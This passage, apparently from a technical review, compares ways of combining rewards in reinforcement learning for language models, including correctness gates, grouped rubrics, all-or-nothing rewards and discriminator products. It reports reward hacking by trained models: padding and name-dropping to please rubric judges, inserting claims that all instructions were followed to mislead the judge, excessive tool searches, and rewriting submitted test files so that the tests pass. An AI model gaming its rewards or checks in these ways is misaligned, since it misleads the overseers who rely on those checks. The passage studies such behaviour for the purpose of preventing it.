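Responses became much shorter, falling from 379 tokens to 139 on Llama-3.1-8B. Whether that justifies losing 14 points of accuracy depends on the application, but the gate does not guarantee that the loss will be small.

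The gate also did not prevent short wrong answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of responses under the gate were short and wrong, compared with 7% under correctness alone. The gate gives no reward for such answers, but a model that learns to be brief on problems it can solve tends to be brief on the others too, because it can't predict which of its answers will be right.

With three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers), the gate kept 82% of the 1.7B model's accuracy under the correctness reward alone, and 90% of the 4B model's. The equal sum reduced accuracy to below 2% on both models.

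On problems that a model can rarely solve, the choice of rule may hardly affect accuracy. On the hard problem set, Llama-3.2-3B reached 20.1% when trained on correctness alone, 17.9% with the gate and 17.2% with the equal sum. The equal-sum model's median response was just eight tokens long, and accuracy alone would barely have revealed that it had stopped solving problems.

### Choosing the primary reward automatically

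A gate works only if the right reward is primary. If brevity were primary, the rule would become R_A(1 + R_P)/2, which gives a short wrong guess a reward of 0.5 and a long correct solution 0. Li and colleagues call the primary reward the anchor and propose a way to choose it without knowing in advance what each reward measures.

The first step is to train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps. The next is to measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, using the KL divergence per token on the copy's own responses. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor. The copies are then discarded, and the real training begins from the starting model.

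Divergence should be large when a model learns a shortcut, because a shortcut is usually something the starting model almost never does. It has to be measured on the trained copy's own responses, since the starting model's responses would rarely include the shortcut. When measured on the starting model's responses, brevity on the 4B model appeared to cause less divergence than correctness (0.15 against 0.68).

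With the intended measure, the method chose correctness in all eight combinations of Qwen model and auxiliary reward. The auxiliary copies diverged 2.8 to 23 times as much as the correctness copies. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the divergence was 3.47 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness.

However, the measure is not directly connected to what the developer wants. In the three-action model, a copy that has fully learned one action has a divergence of −log p, where p is the starting model's probability of that action. The method therefore selects the behavior that the starting model was more likely to produce. It could favor polite wording over correctness if the model is already fairly polite but must change its approach considerably to solve the problems.

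The method can also fail when a reward never varies, as with a format check that the model always passes or a test so hard that the model never passes. If every response earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the copy does not change, so it has the smallest possible divergence. With the impossible test as the anchor, the gate would give every response a reward of 0 and the model would learn nothing.

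Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and they assume that at least one of the rewards has no unlikely shortcut. The gate can also be used without the election. Correctness was the obvious primary reward in every experiment, so a developer who designated it directly would have trained with the same gated reward.

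## Rubric criteria added up or required together

Correctness was the obvious primary reward in the experiments above because math problems have answer keys. Most requests to a chat model don't, so developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one in a response. A rubric may have dozens of criteria, with none marked as primary.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares ways of turning the judge's verdicts into a reward. One of its medical rubrics, for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria. They include listing concrete urgent warning signs (weight 10), not stating a single certain diagnosis (weight 9) and describing whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries (weight 7). The usual reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts, with negative weights for penalties, divided by the total of the positive weights.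 A response that omits the warning signs misses 10 points but can still earn 16 by meeting the other two criteria.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps of GRPO, with eight responses per question and three random seeds. They then scored the models on two measures based on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Coverage, which stands in for the proxy reward, is a weighted sum of scores on criteria specific to each question, much like the training reward. Appropriateness, the gold score, is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training did not use, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

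Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the response should not bury the referral in verbose text.

The size of the fall depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that produced both scores, found a fall of 28.1 points. A second judge, from the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards, found a fall of 8.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels about as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Two other judges, which saw no rubric, compared the responses blind and preferred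 the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a stable decision, so it seems safe to conclude that training made the responses worse.

### How ProRubric groups the criteria

The study's own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. For the car accident, the model sorts the 32 criteria into four groups.

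Let w_i be the weight of criterion i. Let q_i be 1 if the response complies with that criterion, which for a penalty means avoiding the behavior, and 0 otherwise. Group k has a verdict S_k and a weight W_k:

S_k = product of q_i over the criteria in group k

W_k = sum of |w_i| over the criteria in group k

R = Σ W_k S_k / Σ W_k

A response passes a group only if it meets every criterion in it, and the group scores are added together. A response can therefore make up for a missed criterion by passing other groups, but not by meeting the other criteria in the same group.

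The effect on incentives follows from a short derivation. Suppose the model meets criterion i with probability p_i, independently of the other criteria. A group then passes with a probability equal to the product of its p values, and the expected reward is the weighted average of those products. Differentiating with respect to p_i removes that factor from the product:

gain per unit of p_i = (W_k / Σ W) × (product of the other p values in the group)

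Under the plain sum, the gain is just the criterion's share of the total weight, whatever else the response contains.

For example, a rubric might have 12 equally weighted criteria in three groups of four. In one group, the model makes the right triage decision with probability 0.2, gives a reminder to drink fluids with probability 0.5, and meets each of the other two criteria with probability 0.9. The table shows how much expected reward the model gains by raising either of the first two probabilities by 0.5.

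| Improvement | Plain sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids reminder, from 0.5 to 1.0 | +0.042 | +0.027 |
| Triage decision, from 0.2 to 0.7 | +0.042 | +0.068 |

The sum gives the same reward for the triage decision and the reminder, and the reminder is much easier to learn. Grouping gives two and a half times as much reward for the triage decision. In general, improving the criterion that the model meets least often raises the reward most within its group. The exception is a group with two criteria that the model never meets, where improving either one alone adds no reward.

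Real criteria are not independent. ProRubric's generator rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph, and the judge gives the whole paragraph a single pass or fail rather than multiplying separate verdicts.

Each paragraph also ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group however good the rest of the response is. These clauses cover harms that are missing from the original checklist, so requiring all of its criteria together would not catch them.

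The researchers tested these incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward, in points out of 100. The middle column uses ProRubric's groups with the original wording and no failure clauses.

| Edit | Plain sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
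| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With grouping, name-dropping no longer raised the reward, and the needless test now lowered it noticeably under ProRubric. But deleting the key recommendation lowered every reward only slightly. A possible reason is that, under the formula, losing a criterion lowers a grouped reward only if the rest of the group is met, and many of the untrained model's groups may already have failed.

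### What restored appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed one feature of the training at a time to test whether aggregation caused the damage. The table's results for trained models are averages over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
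| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost by adding up the criteria. Halving the limit on response length made responses 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 points, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

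Two rewards that did not require every criterion to hold did as well as ProRubric. One was the holistic score, for which the judge read the original checklist and rated the whole response from 1 to 10. The other was partial credit, which gave each group one of four grades instead of a pass or fail. The results therefore do not show that a strict conjunction is best, and the researchers say explicitly that they do not claim it is the better operator. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion separately and adds the results.

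The experiment showed little benefit from the failure clauses. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, while ProRubric's scores ranged from 34.5 to 39.8 across seeds. The removal was also incomplete because it deleted only sentences matching a list of explicit failure expressions.

Every reward in the table lowered the model's appropriateness score. Qwen3-8B's score also fell, from 62.5 untrained to 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score. The researchers argue that the untrained model scores well by giving conservative answers that miss most of what the rubrics require, and its low coverage supports this. It is unclear whether ProRubric improved the 4B model overall. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric-trained model in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

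The researchers also used these rubrics without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate a published set of responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about equal to ProRubric's. But on the 8B model, the same fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

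### How strong was the weighted sum?

The study tried only one set of new weights. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have risen from 13.5% of the positive weight to about 38%, so most of the reward would still have come from other criteria. Much larger weights remain untested, as do other changes to the sum, such as Rubric Dropout's random omission of criteria.

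GRPO's standardization may also have weakened the new weights, as in the math experiments, because when all eight responses to a question miss a critical criterion, that criterion's weight has no effect.

The KL penalty received a fuller test, with three strengths applied to both rewards. Each cell gives appropriateness and then coverage.

| KL coefficient | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
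| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

With the sum, only the strongest penalty restored appropriateness, and it left coverage 1.8 points above the untrained model. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by stopping learning. With ProRubric, a coefficient of 0.01 gave a more useful compromise: coverage stayed 3.9 points higher, while appropriateness fell 6.1 points. At the strongest penalty, ProRubric's lead over the sum narrowed to 4.3 points, below the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

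The best weighted sum without a KL penalty used an extra item in every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The item had the same weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a fifth and a half of the weight of the entire original checklist. With this item, the plain sum scored 34.2 for appropriateness, almost the same as grouping the original criteria (34.9). ProRubric with the extra item scored 43.1. The researchers leave the item out of their method because it is close to what the physicians' criteria test, so the comparison favors it.

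### Failures that the rubric leaves out

The effect of that one item supports a rival explanation, that rubrics cause this kind of failure by leaving important faults unspecified. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with summed criteria. Even with a strong training judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

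Mahmoud and colleagues present this evidence as correlational, and they did not compare the sum with another way of combining the criteria. The ProRubric experiments made that comparison, and they show that how the criteria are combined matters even when their wording stays fixed. But they also support the rival account, that the problem comes from missing criteria. Adding the missing criterion to the sum recovered 8.2 points, grouping the existing criteria recovered 8.9, and ProRubric with the added criterion recovered 17.1. Missing criteria and compensation between criteria therefore seem to contribute about equally.

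Mahmoud and colleagues measured a separate problem, errors by the training judge, using a panel of three frontier models. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

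In the most common error, which made up 33% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response with only one of them. This matters for grouping because ProRubric gives a whole group of criteria a single verdict that requires all of them to be met. A judge that overlooks missing parts would pass a response that meets only some of the criteria, and the reward would again let met criteria compensate for unmet ones. The choice of judge therefore matters more for a grouped rubric, even though the formula is stricter.

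### Science, dialogue and writing

ProRubric trained separate Qwen3-4B models for three other domains. It compared them on 200 prompts per domain, using four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user, avoiding padding, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows changes from the untrained model, averaged over three seeds.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with plain sum | Change with ProRubric |
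|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Changing only the aggregation recovered less than 40% of the loss in medicine but most of it in dialogue. Grouping the original criteria did slightly better than ProRubric in the only seed where the two can be compared.

In science, by contrast, grouping the original criteria, scoring them holistically and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The researchers suggest that science criteria describe whole derivations, so a long list of them overburdens the judge. If so, ProRubric's advantage in science comes from combining rewriting with grouping, and the science results offer little support for the claim that aggregation alone is responsible.

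It is also uncertain how much training on the sum had worsened the science answers. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the sum to the untrained one in 262 of 300 pairs, because it judged the added completeness worth the length. GPT-5.6-luna, however, preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs.

The researchers attribute the differences between domains to what each rubric rewards. In medicine, naming an item without analyzing it increased the reward 32% as much as adding real but unrequested material did. The figure was 13% in dialogue and zero in science, because a model can't satisfy a criterion about a derivation just by mentioning the derivation. Adding unrequested material increased the reward in all four domains, which would explain why science answers became padded even though naming items without analysis didn't increase the reward.

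The writing domain does not fit this account. Its rubrics awarded 18.9 points for unrequested material, more than the science rubrics did, yet appropriateness rose. The researchers leave this unexplained. They note that the domains differ in both tasks and rubrics, with about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the others, so four domains are too few to separate the causes.

ProRubric averaged 46.9 over seven standard benchmarks on the 4B model, compared with 45.6 for the sum. But it scored lower on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9), a test of research questions that rewards breadth.

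### Criteria that depend on other criteria

ProRubric treats all the criteria in a group alike. But in many rubrics, one criterion makes sense only if another holds. A response should not earn full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when criteria are summed without accounting for such dependencies, so that a response gets credit for the dependent criterion even when the other does not hold.

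Their method, GEAR, maps the dependencies in each rubric before training and then discounts any criterion whose prerequisites are in doubt:

q_i = p_i × product over prerequisites j of [q_j + (1 − q_j)λ]

Here p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, q_j is the adjusted score of prerequisite j, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

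Suppose the judge scores use of evidence at 0.9 and factual grounding, a strong prerequisite, at 0.3. The discount is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the evidence criterion counts for about 0.40. A plain sum would count it at 0.9, and a hard gate, which treats the prerequisite as either met or unmet, would count it at 0 if the judge found the facts wrong. Both the discount and the hard gate are one-sided, since a response with sound facts and no evidence still earns credit for its facts.

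The table shows average scores on three benchmarks for medical, writing and legal tasks, over three training runs.

| Model | Plain sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate scored 1.1 to 3.5 points below the plain sum in all six combinations of model and benchmark. In mathematics, by contrast, a gate on correctness clearly beat the sum. The difference may come from how reliable the gating condition is. Answer keys for math problems are rarely wrong, but a judge model can easily misjudge factual grounding, and a hard gate then removes credit that the response deserved. Lv and colleagues say they use a partial discount because hard gates are brittle in this way.

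One of the three benchmarks is HealthBench. Its question-specific score is the coverage measure that rose in the ProRubric study while appropriateness fell. GEAR's gains therefore show that discounting helps a model satisfy rubrics, but they are weaker evidence that its answers are better in ways the rubrics don't measure.

### All-or-nothing rewards for following instructions

A rubric for following instructions is closer to a true conjunction, because a user who sets eight requirements usually wants all eight met. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on such rubrics with three rewards. The first was 1 only if the response met every criterion, the second was the fraction of criteria met, and the third was the average of the two.

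| Reward | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half and half | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The three scores for the half-and-half reward average 52.8, not the reported 55.7. Since 55.7 is also the single-turn score, it may be a copying error. The reported averages improve steadily as the reward becomes stricter, but with 52.8 the half-and-half reward comes last and that pattern disappears.

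The scores in individual columns also don't consistently favor the stricter reward. The fraction reward scored 8 points higher than all-or-nothing on multi-turn conversations but about 17 points lower on single-turn prompts, where it fell well below the starting model. He and colleagues report one score per reward with no measure of variation between runs, so some of these differences could be noise.

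The benchmark also favors the strict reward because it counts a response as successful only if the response meets every criterion in the rubric, the same standard the all-or-nothing reward uses. A response that meets seven of eight criteria scores zero, however useful it might be. He and colleagues acknowledge that their result is consistent with how the benchmark scores responses.

They also suggest that the fraction reward might be noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. But requiring every criterion to be met can magnify such mistakes. If a judge correctly recognizes each met criterion 95% of the time, independently, a perfect response to an eight-part rubric passes only 66% of the time, while under the fraction reward it earns 0.95 on average.

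The all-or-nothing reward has a clearer advantage against one exploit. Early in the project, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such artifacts and one against responses that break off in mid-sentence. A response that fails either one gets no reward under the all-or-nothing rule. Under the fraction reward, it loses only about a tenth in a ten-item rubric, and could easily make up for that by misleading the judge on the other criteria.

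### When no response passes everything

An all-or-nothing reward teaches GRPO nothing about a prompt unless at least one sampled response passes every check. If each response does so with probability p, a group of n responses contains a success with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a response must pass five independent checks and passes each half the time, it passes all five about 3% of the time, and 22% of groups of eight responses contain at least one success. With ten such checks, fewer than 1% of groups do. Even when ProRubric used a single group of criteria, which reduces the whole checklist to one verdict, every response received the same reward in about two-thirds of the response groups.

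Yamashita and colleagues measured this loss on three instruction-following datasets, using responses sampled before training. The first column of figures is calculated from their results.

| Dataset | No response passes everything | Groups with a signal, all-or-nothing | Groups with a signal, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5 | 64.9% | 17.7% | 47.7% |
| MulDimIF | 41.0% | 43.0% | 74.8% |
| MathIF | 68.5% | 26.4% | 75.5% |

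IFM5 has up to five constraints per prompt. MulDimIF varies the number and kind of constraints, and MathIF combines constraints with math problems. On IFM5, the fraction reward produced a learning signal from nearly three times as many groups.

They also varied the number of possible programs in their toy programming task. The all-or-nothing reward succeeded in all five seeds in the smallest version, three in the middle one and none in the largest. The average of the checks succeeded in four, five and three, so the all-or-nothing reward was slightly more reliable only in the smallest version.

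Training on real tasks usually produced much smaller differences. The next table shows the percentage of test problems on which the trained model passed every check. MBPP and APPS are sets of programming problems.

| Test | All-or-nothing | Fraction | Pareto ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| APPS | 23.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
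| MulDimIF | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MathIF, thinking disabled | 20.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| MathIF, thinking enabled | 22.6 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

The all-or-nothing and fraction rewards finished within about a point of each other in six of the seven rows. In the seventh, the fraction reward was 8 points better. The all-or-nothing reward again matched the tests, which also require every check to pass, but it did not have the advantage it had in AdvancedIF. The early loss of signal may matter less when a model improves quickly, because full successes then become more common during training.

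The last column shows the method Yamashita and colleagues propose, which compares responses check by check instead of combining the checks into one number. It ranks one response above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 ranks above one that passes only test 1. Neither can be ranked against a program that passes only test 3, so training does not favor either program in such a pair. Passing one check therefore cannot make up for failing another, but the model can still learn from partial success. Before training, the method provided a signal from almost exactly as many groups as the fraction reward did.

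Pareto ranking had the highest score in every row, but it also replaced GRPO with a different training objective. Qwen3-0.6B passed every test on 44.7% of the MBPP problems only when the researchers used both the Pareto rankings and the new objective. When they used the same rankings in GRPO, the result was 40.5%, no better than with either of the simpler rewards. When they kept the new objective but ranked programs by the fraction of tests passed, the result was 42.0%.

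## Paying for reasoning, tool use or style only when the answer is right

In many tasks, a checker can tell whether the final result is right, which gives them a single most important criterion that rubrics often lack. The developer may also want sound reasoning, proper use of evidence, sensible searches or readable code. An extra reward for such a quality can go to every response or only to correct ones, and several studies have trained models both ways.

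Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, did this for mathematical proofs. Each of their 151 competition-style problems defines a new concept and asks three questions about it, the last of which is usually a claim to prove. A judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the response with a human solution. It decides whether the proof is correct (c = 1 or 0) and scores the reasoning from 1 to 5 (p). The reward is:

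R = c × [0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)]

A correct proof receives a reward between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one receives 0. During training, but not at test time, the prompt also includes solutions to the first two questions as hints.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, rewarded the use of evidence. Their training questions require a model to follow a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles, hidden among other documents in a text of about 128,000 tokens. The extra reward E is the share of the chain's entities that the response mentions, divided by the highest share in its group. With c = 1 for a correct final answer, the reward is:

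R = c × (0.7 + 0.3E)

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, rewarded tool use. They trained a judge model to look up facts and then choose the better of two long answers. It earns c = 1 for the right choice and an extra reward T for calling the right search tools:

R = c × (1 + 0.5T)

All three rules are one-sided gates. Apart from a constant factor, they have the same form as trust-anchored gating, with λ of about 0.67, 0.43 and 0.5. To test the gate, each team also trained a model that could earn the extra reward even when its answer was wrong.

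| Study | Trained model | Measure | Gated | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Problems solved | 45.65% | 39.13% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Average of five benchmarks | 59.0 | 57.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Correct choices | 86.9% | Not reported |

Tu and colleagues also tried a soft gate, which can give wrong proofs some reward, and it reached 41.30%. They describe the ungated reward as a linear combination but don't report its weights or the soft gate's.

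### How much the gate adds

The proof results come from only 46 test problems, so the gate's lead is three problems over the ungated reward and two over the soft gate. Each figure is an average over three training runs, but chance could still produce differences almost this large.

Changing the 0.6 in the formula to 0.5 or 0.7 should have had no effect on training, because Tu and colleagues sampled only two responses per prompt, which is unusual. When GRPO standardizes two different rewards, the higher one gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one gets −1, however close they are, so only their order matters. Under the gate, that order doesn't depend on how the reward is divided between correctness and reasoning. A correct proof always scores higher than a wrong one, two correct proofs rank by their reasoning scores, and two wrong ones tie.

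Yet accuracy was 42.75% with 0.5, 45.65% with 0.6 and 42.03% with 0.7. If the training used GRPO's usual standardization, these differences must be almost entirely noise. The three settings average 43.5%, which would put the gate about one problem ahead of the soft gate and two ahead of the ungated reward. The reported 45.65% was also the best result from nine gated settings, which varied the 4 in the formula as well. The worst scored 39.37%, about the same as the ungated reward.

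Sampling in pairs could also make an ungated reward more harmful. When both proofs are wrong, the one with the better reasoning score gets an advantage of +1, the same advantage a correct proof gets over a wrong one. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, 49% of pairs contain two wrong proofs, and in those pairs the ungated reward can only train the model to write wrong proofs that look better.

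In the long-document experiment, the gate's lead came mainly from two of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gated | Ungated |
|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 41.8 | 37.0 |
| MRCR | 45.8 | 40.5 |
| FRAMES | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| LongReason | 83.8 | 83.1 |

Lin and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run and give no results from repeated runs, so the 1.9-point difference in the averages is uncertain.

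The extra reward made a larger difference than the gate. Training on correctness alone gave an average of 53.7. Adding the extra reward without a gate raised this by 3.4 points, and gating it added another 1.9. In the brevity experiments, by contrast, adding an ungated reward made models stop solving problems. A likely reason is that finding the right entities helps a model answer the question, whereas an extremely short response leaves no room to work it out. A gate would then matter less when the extra reward competes less with correctness.

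Lin and colleagues varied the weight on the extra reward only when using the gate. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave averages of 58.3, 59.0 and 57.1. The gated reward with a weight of 0.5 did no better than the ungated reward with a weight of 0.3. They did not test an ungated reward with a weight of 0.1.

### Did the ungated models exploit the reward?

Tu and colleagues report hacking rates of 0% with the hard gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 34.2% with no gate. They define the rate as the share of wrong responses whose reasoning score is 3 or more. Under this definition, a hard gate does not guarantee a rate of zero, because it cancels the reward for a wrong proof but the judge still scores the reasoning. The judge's instructions cap that score at 3 when the proof is wrong, and a 3 still counts as hacking.

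The 0% also conflicts with another result. With the hard gate, the average reasoning score over all test responses was 3.89. Suppose that every correct response scored 5 and that no wrong response scored above 2, as a hacking rate of zero requires. The average would then be:

0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37

If wrong responses could score up to 3, the highest possible average would be 3.91. To reach 3.89, nearly all wrong responses would have to score 3, and the hacking rate would be close to 100%.

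The 0% figure makes more sense if it counts wrong responses that earned a reward for a high reasoning score. A hard gate makes that impossible, so the rate would be zero whatever the model wrote. Either way, the figure is not evidence that the gated model stopped producing plausible but wrong proofs.

The long-document study has a different problem. Lin and colleagues observed that the ungated model earned a higher combined reward, even though it did worse on both correctness and entity mentions. They interpret this as a sign that the reward was misleading. But the ungated rule pays more for the same behavior. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and E averages 0.8 for correct answers and 0.5 for wrong ones. The average rewards are:

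gated: 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.47

ungated: 0.47 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.545

A worse model, with 45% of its answers correct, would still earn about 0.51 under the ungated rule, so the higher combined reward doesn't show that the model found an exploit.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the ungated model was learning to list entities from the documents without reasoning about them. If so, its entity score should have risen, but it was lower than the gated model's. The researchers did not count such lists. The results are consistent with a simpler explanation, that rewarding wrong answers weakened the incentive to answer correctly.

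Around step 120, many of the gated model's responses reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. The gate limited the damage by giving no reward to these responses, even if they mentioned every entity. Average response length fell for a while before rising again.

In the tool-use study, Hu and colleagues compared two gated rewards and found no statistically significant difference in average accuracy, which was 86.9% with a weight of 0.5 on tool use and 89.6% with a weight of 1. When they removed the gate, the model hacked the reward by searching excessively during both training and evaluation. The lack of a significant difference concerns only the weight, so it isn't evidence against using the gate.

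Still, the evidence of hacking is weak. Hu and colleagues show a training curve for the ungated reward but don't report the number of searches or the model's accuracy. The extra searches were probably wasteful, but it is unknown whether they also led to worse choices. The paper also doesn't explain why its main results list an average accuracy of 91.33% for what appears to be the same gated model that scored 86.9% in this comparison.

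A correctness gate is also a weaker safeguard in this task than in the others, because a model that guesses between two answers can still earn the tool-use reward about half the time. When that reward was removed entirely, the model avoided searching and its performance fell noticeably.

### Products when the checker can be fooled

A one-sided gate depends on its checker. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a task whose checker is easy to fool. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it submits its solution along with the file of tests that will check it. It should leave the tests unchanged, but it can pass by rewriting them.

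Their method, VARL, adds a second model called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the trained model's outputs from a set of demonstrations. People wrote the demonstrations for the bug-fixing and story-writing tasks. For the number task, known as countdown code, they came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. Let V be 1 if the solution passes the submitted tests, and let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. Damani and colleagues compared two rewards:

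product: R = V × D

sum: R = V + D

The product is stricter than the gates above, because a solution that passes the tests gets almost no reward if the discriminator identifies it as written by the model. The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B for countdown code and Qwen2.5-7B for bug fixing, and did not include other weights in the sum.

On countdown code, the product did much better. The paper's explanation is that hacking is easy for the model to learn but also easy for the discriminator to detect. To see why both conditions matter, suppose the discriminator's score D is 0.05 when the model has rewritten the tests and 0.5 when it has not (these scores are made up). The table gives the average reward for each strategy, with a one-sided gate for comparison.

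| Rule | Rewrite the tests | Honest, 20% correct | Honest, 60% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, V + D | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| One-sided gate, V(1 + D)/2 | 0.525 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Product, V × D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The model began with a true accuracy of about 20%. Under the sum, honest attempts get more reward than rewriting the tests only when accuracy is above 55%, and a model that learns to cheat early may never reach that accuracy. Under the product, honest attempts get more reward once accuracy exceeds 10%.

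The one-sided gate does worse than the sum in this example. Rewriting the tests gets more reward than honest work with 60% accuracy, because the gate always rewards passing the tests and gives nothing for an honest failure. A gate on correctness therefore offers no protection when the model can fake correctness, and the second reward must be able to cancel the first.

Giving the discriminator more weight might have made the sum work. With R = V + 2D, rewriting the tests would earn 1.10, while honest attempts would earn 1.20 at 20% accuracy. The experiment did not test this obvious alternative to the product.

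Damani and colleagues measured hacking as the pass rate on the submitted tests minus the pass rate on the original tests. VARL's hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while its true accuracy reached 60%. Training on the submitted tests alone left the hacking rate above 96% at all three KL penalty strengths. These figures show that adding a discriminator helped, but not how much of the benefit came from multiplying, because the comparison between the product and the sum appears only in a chart.

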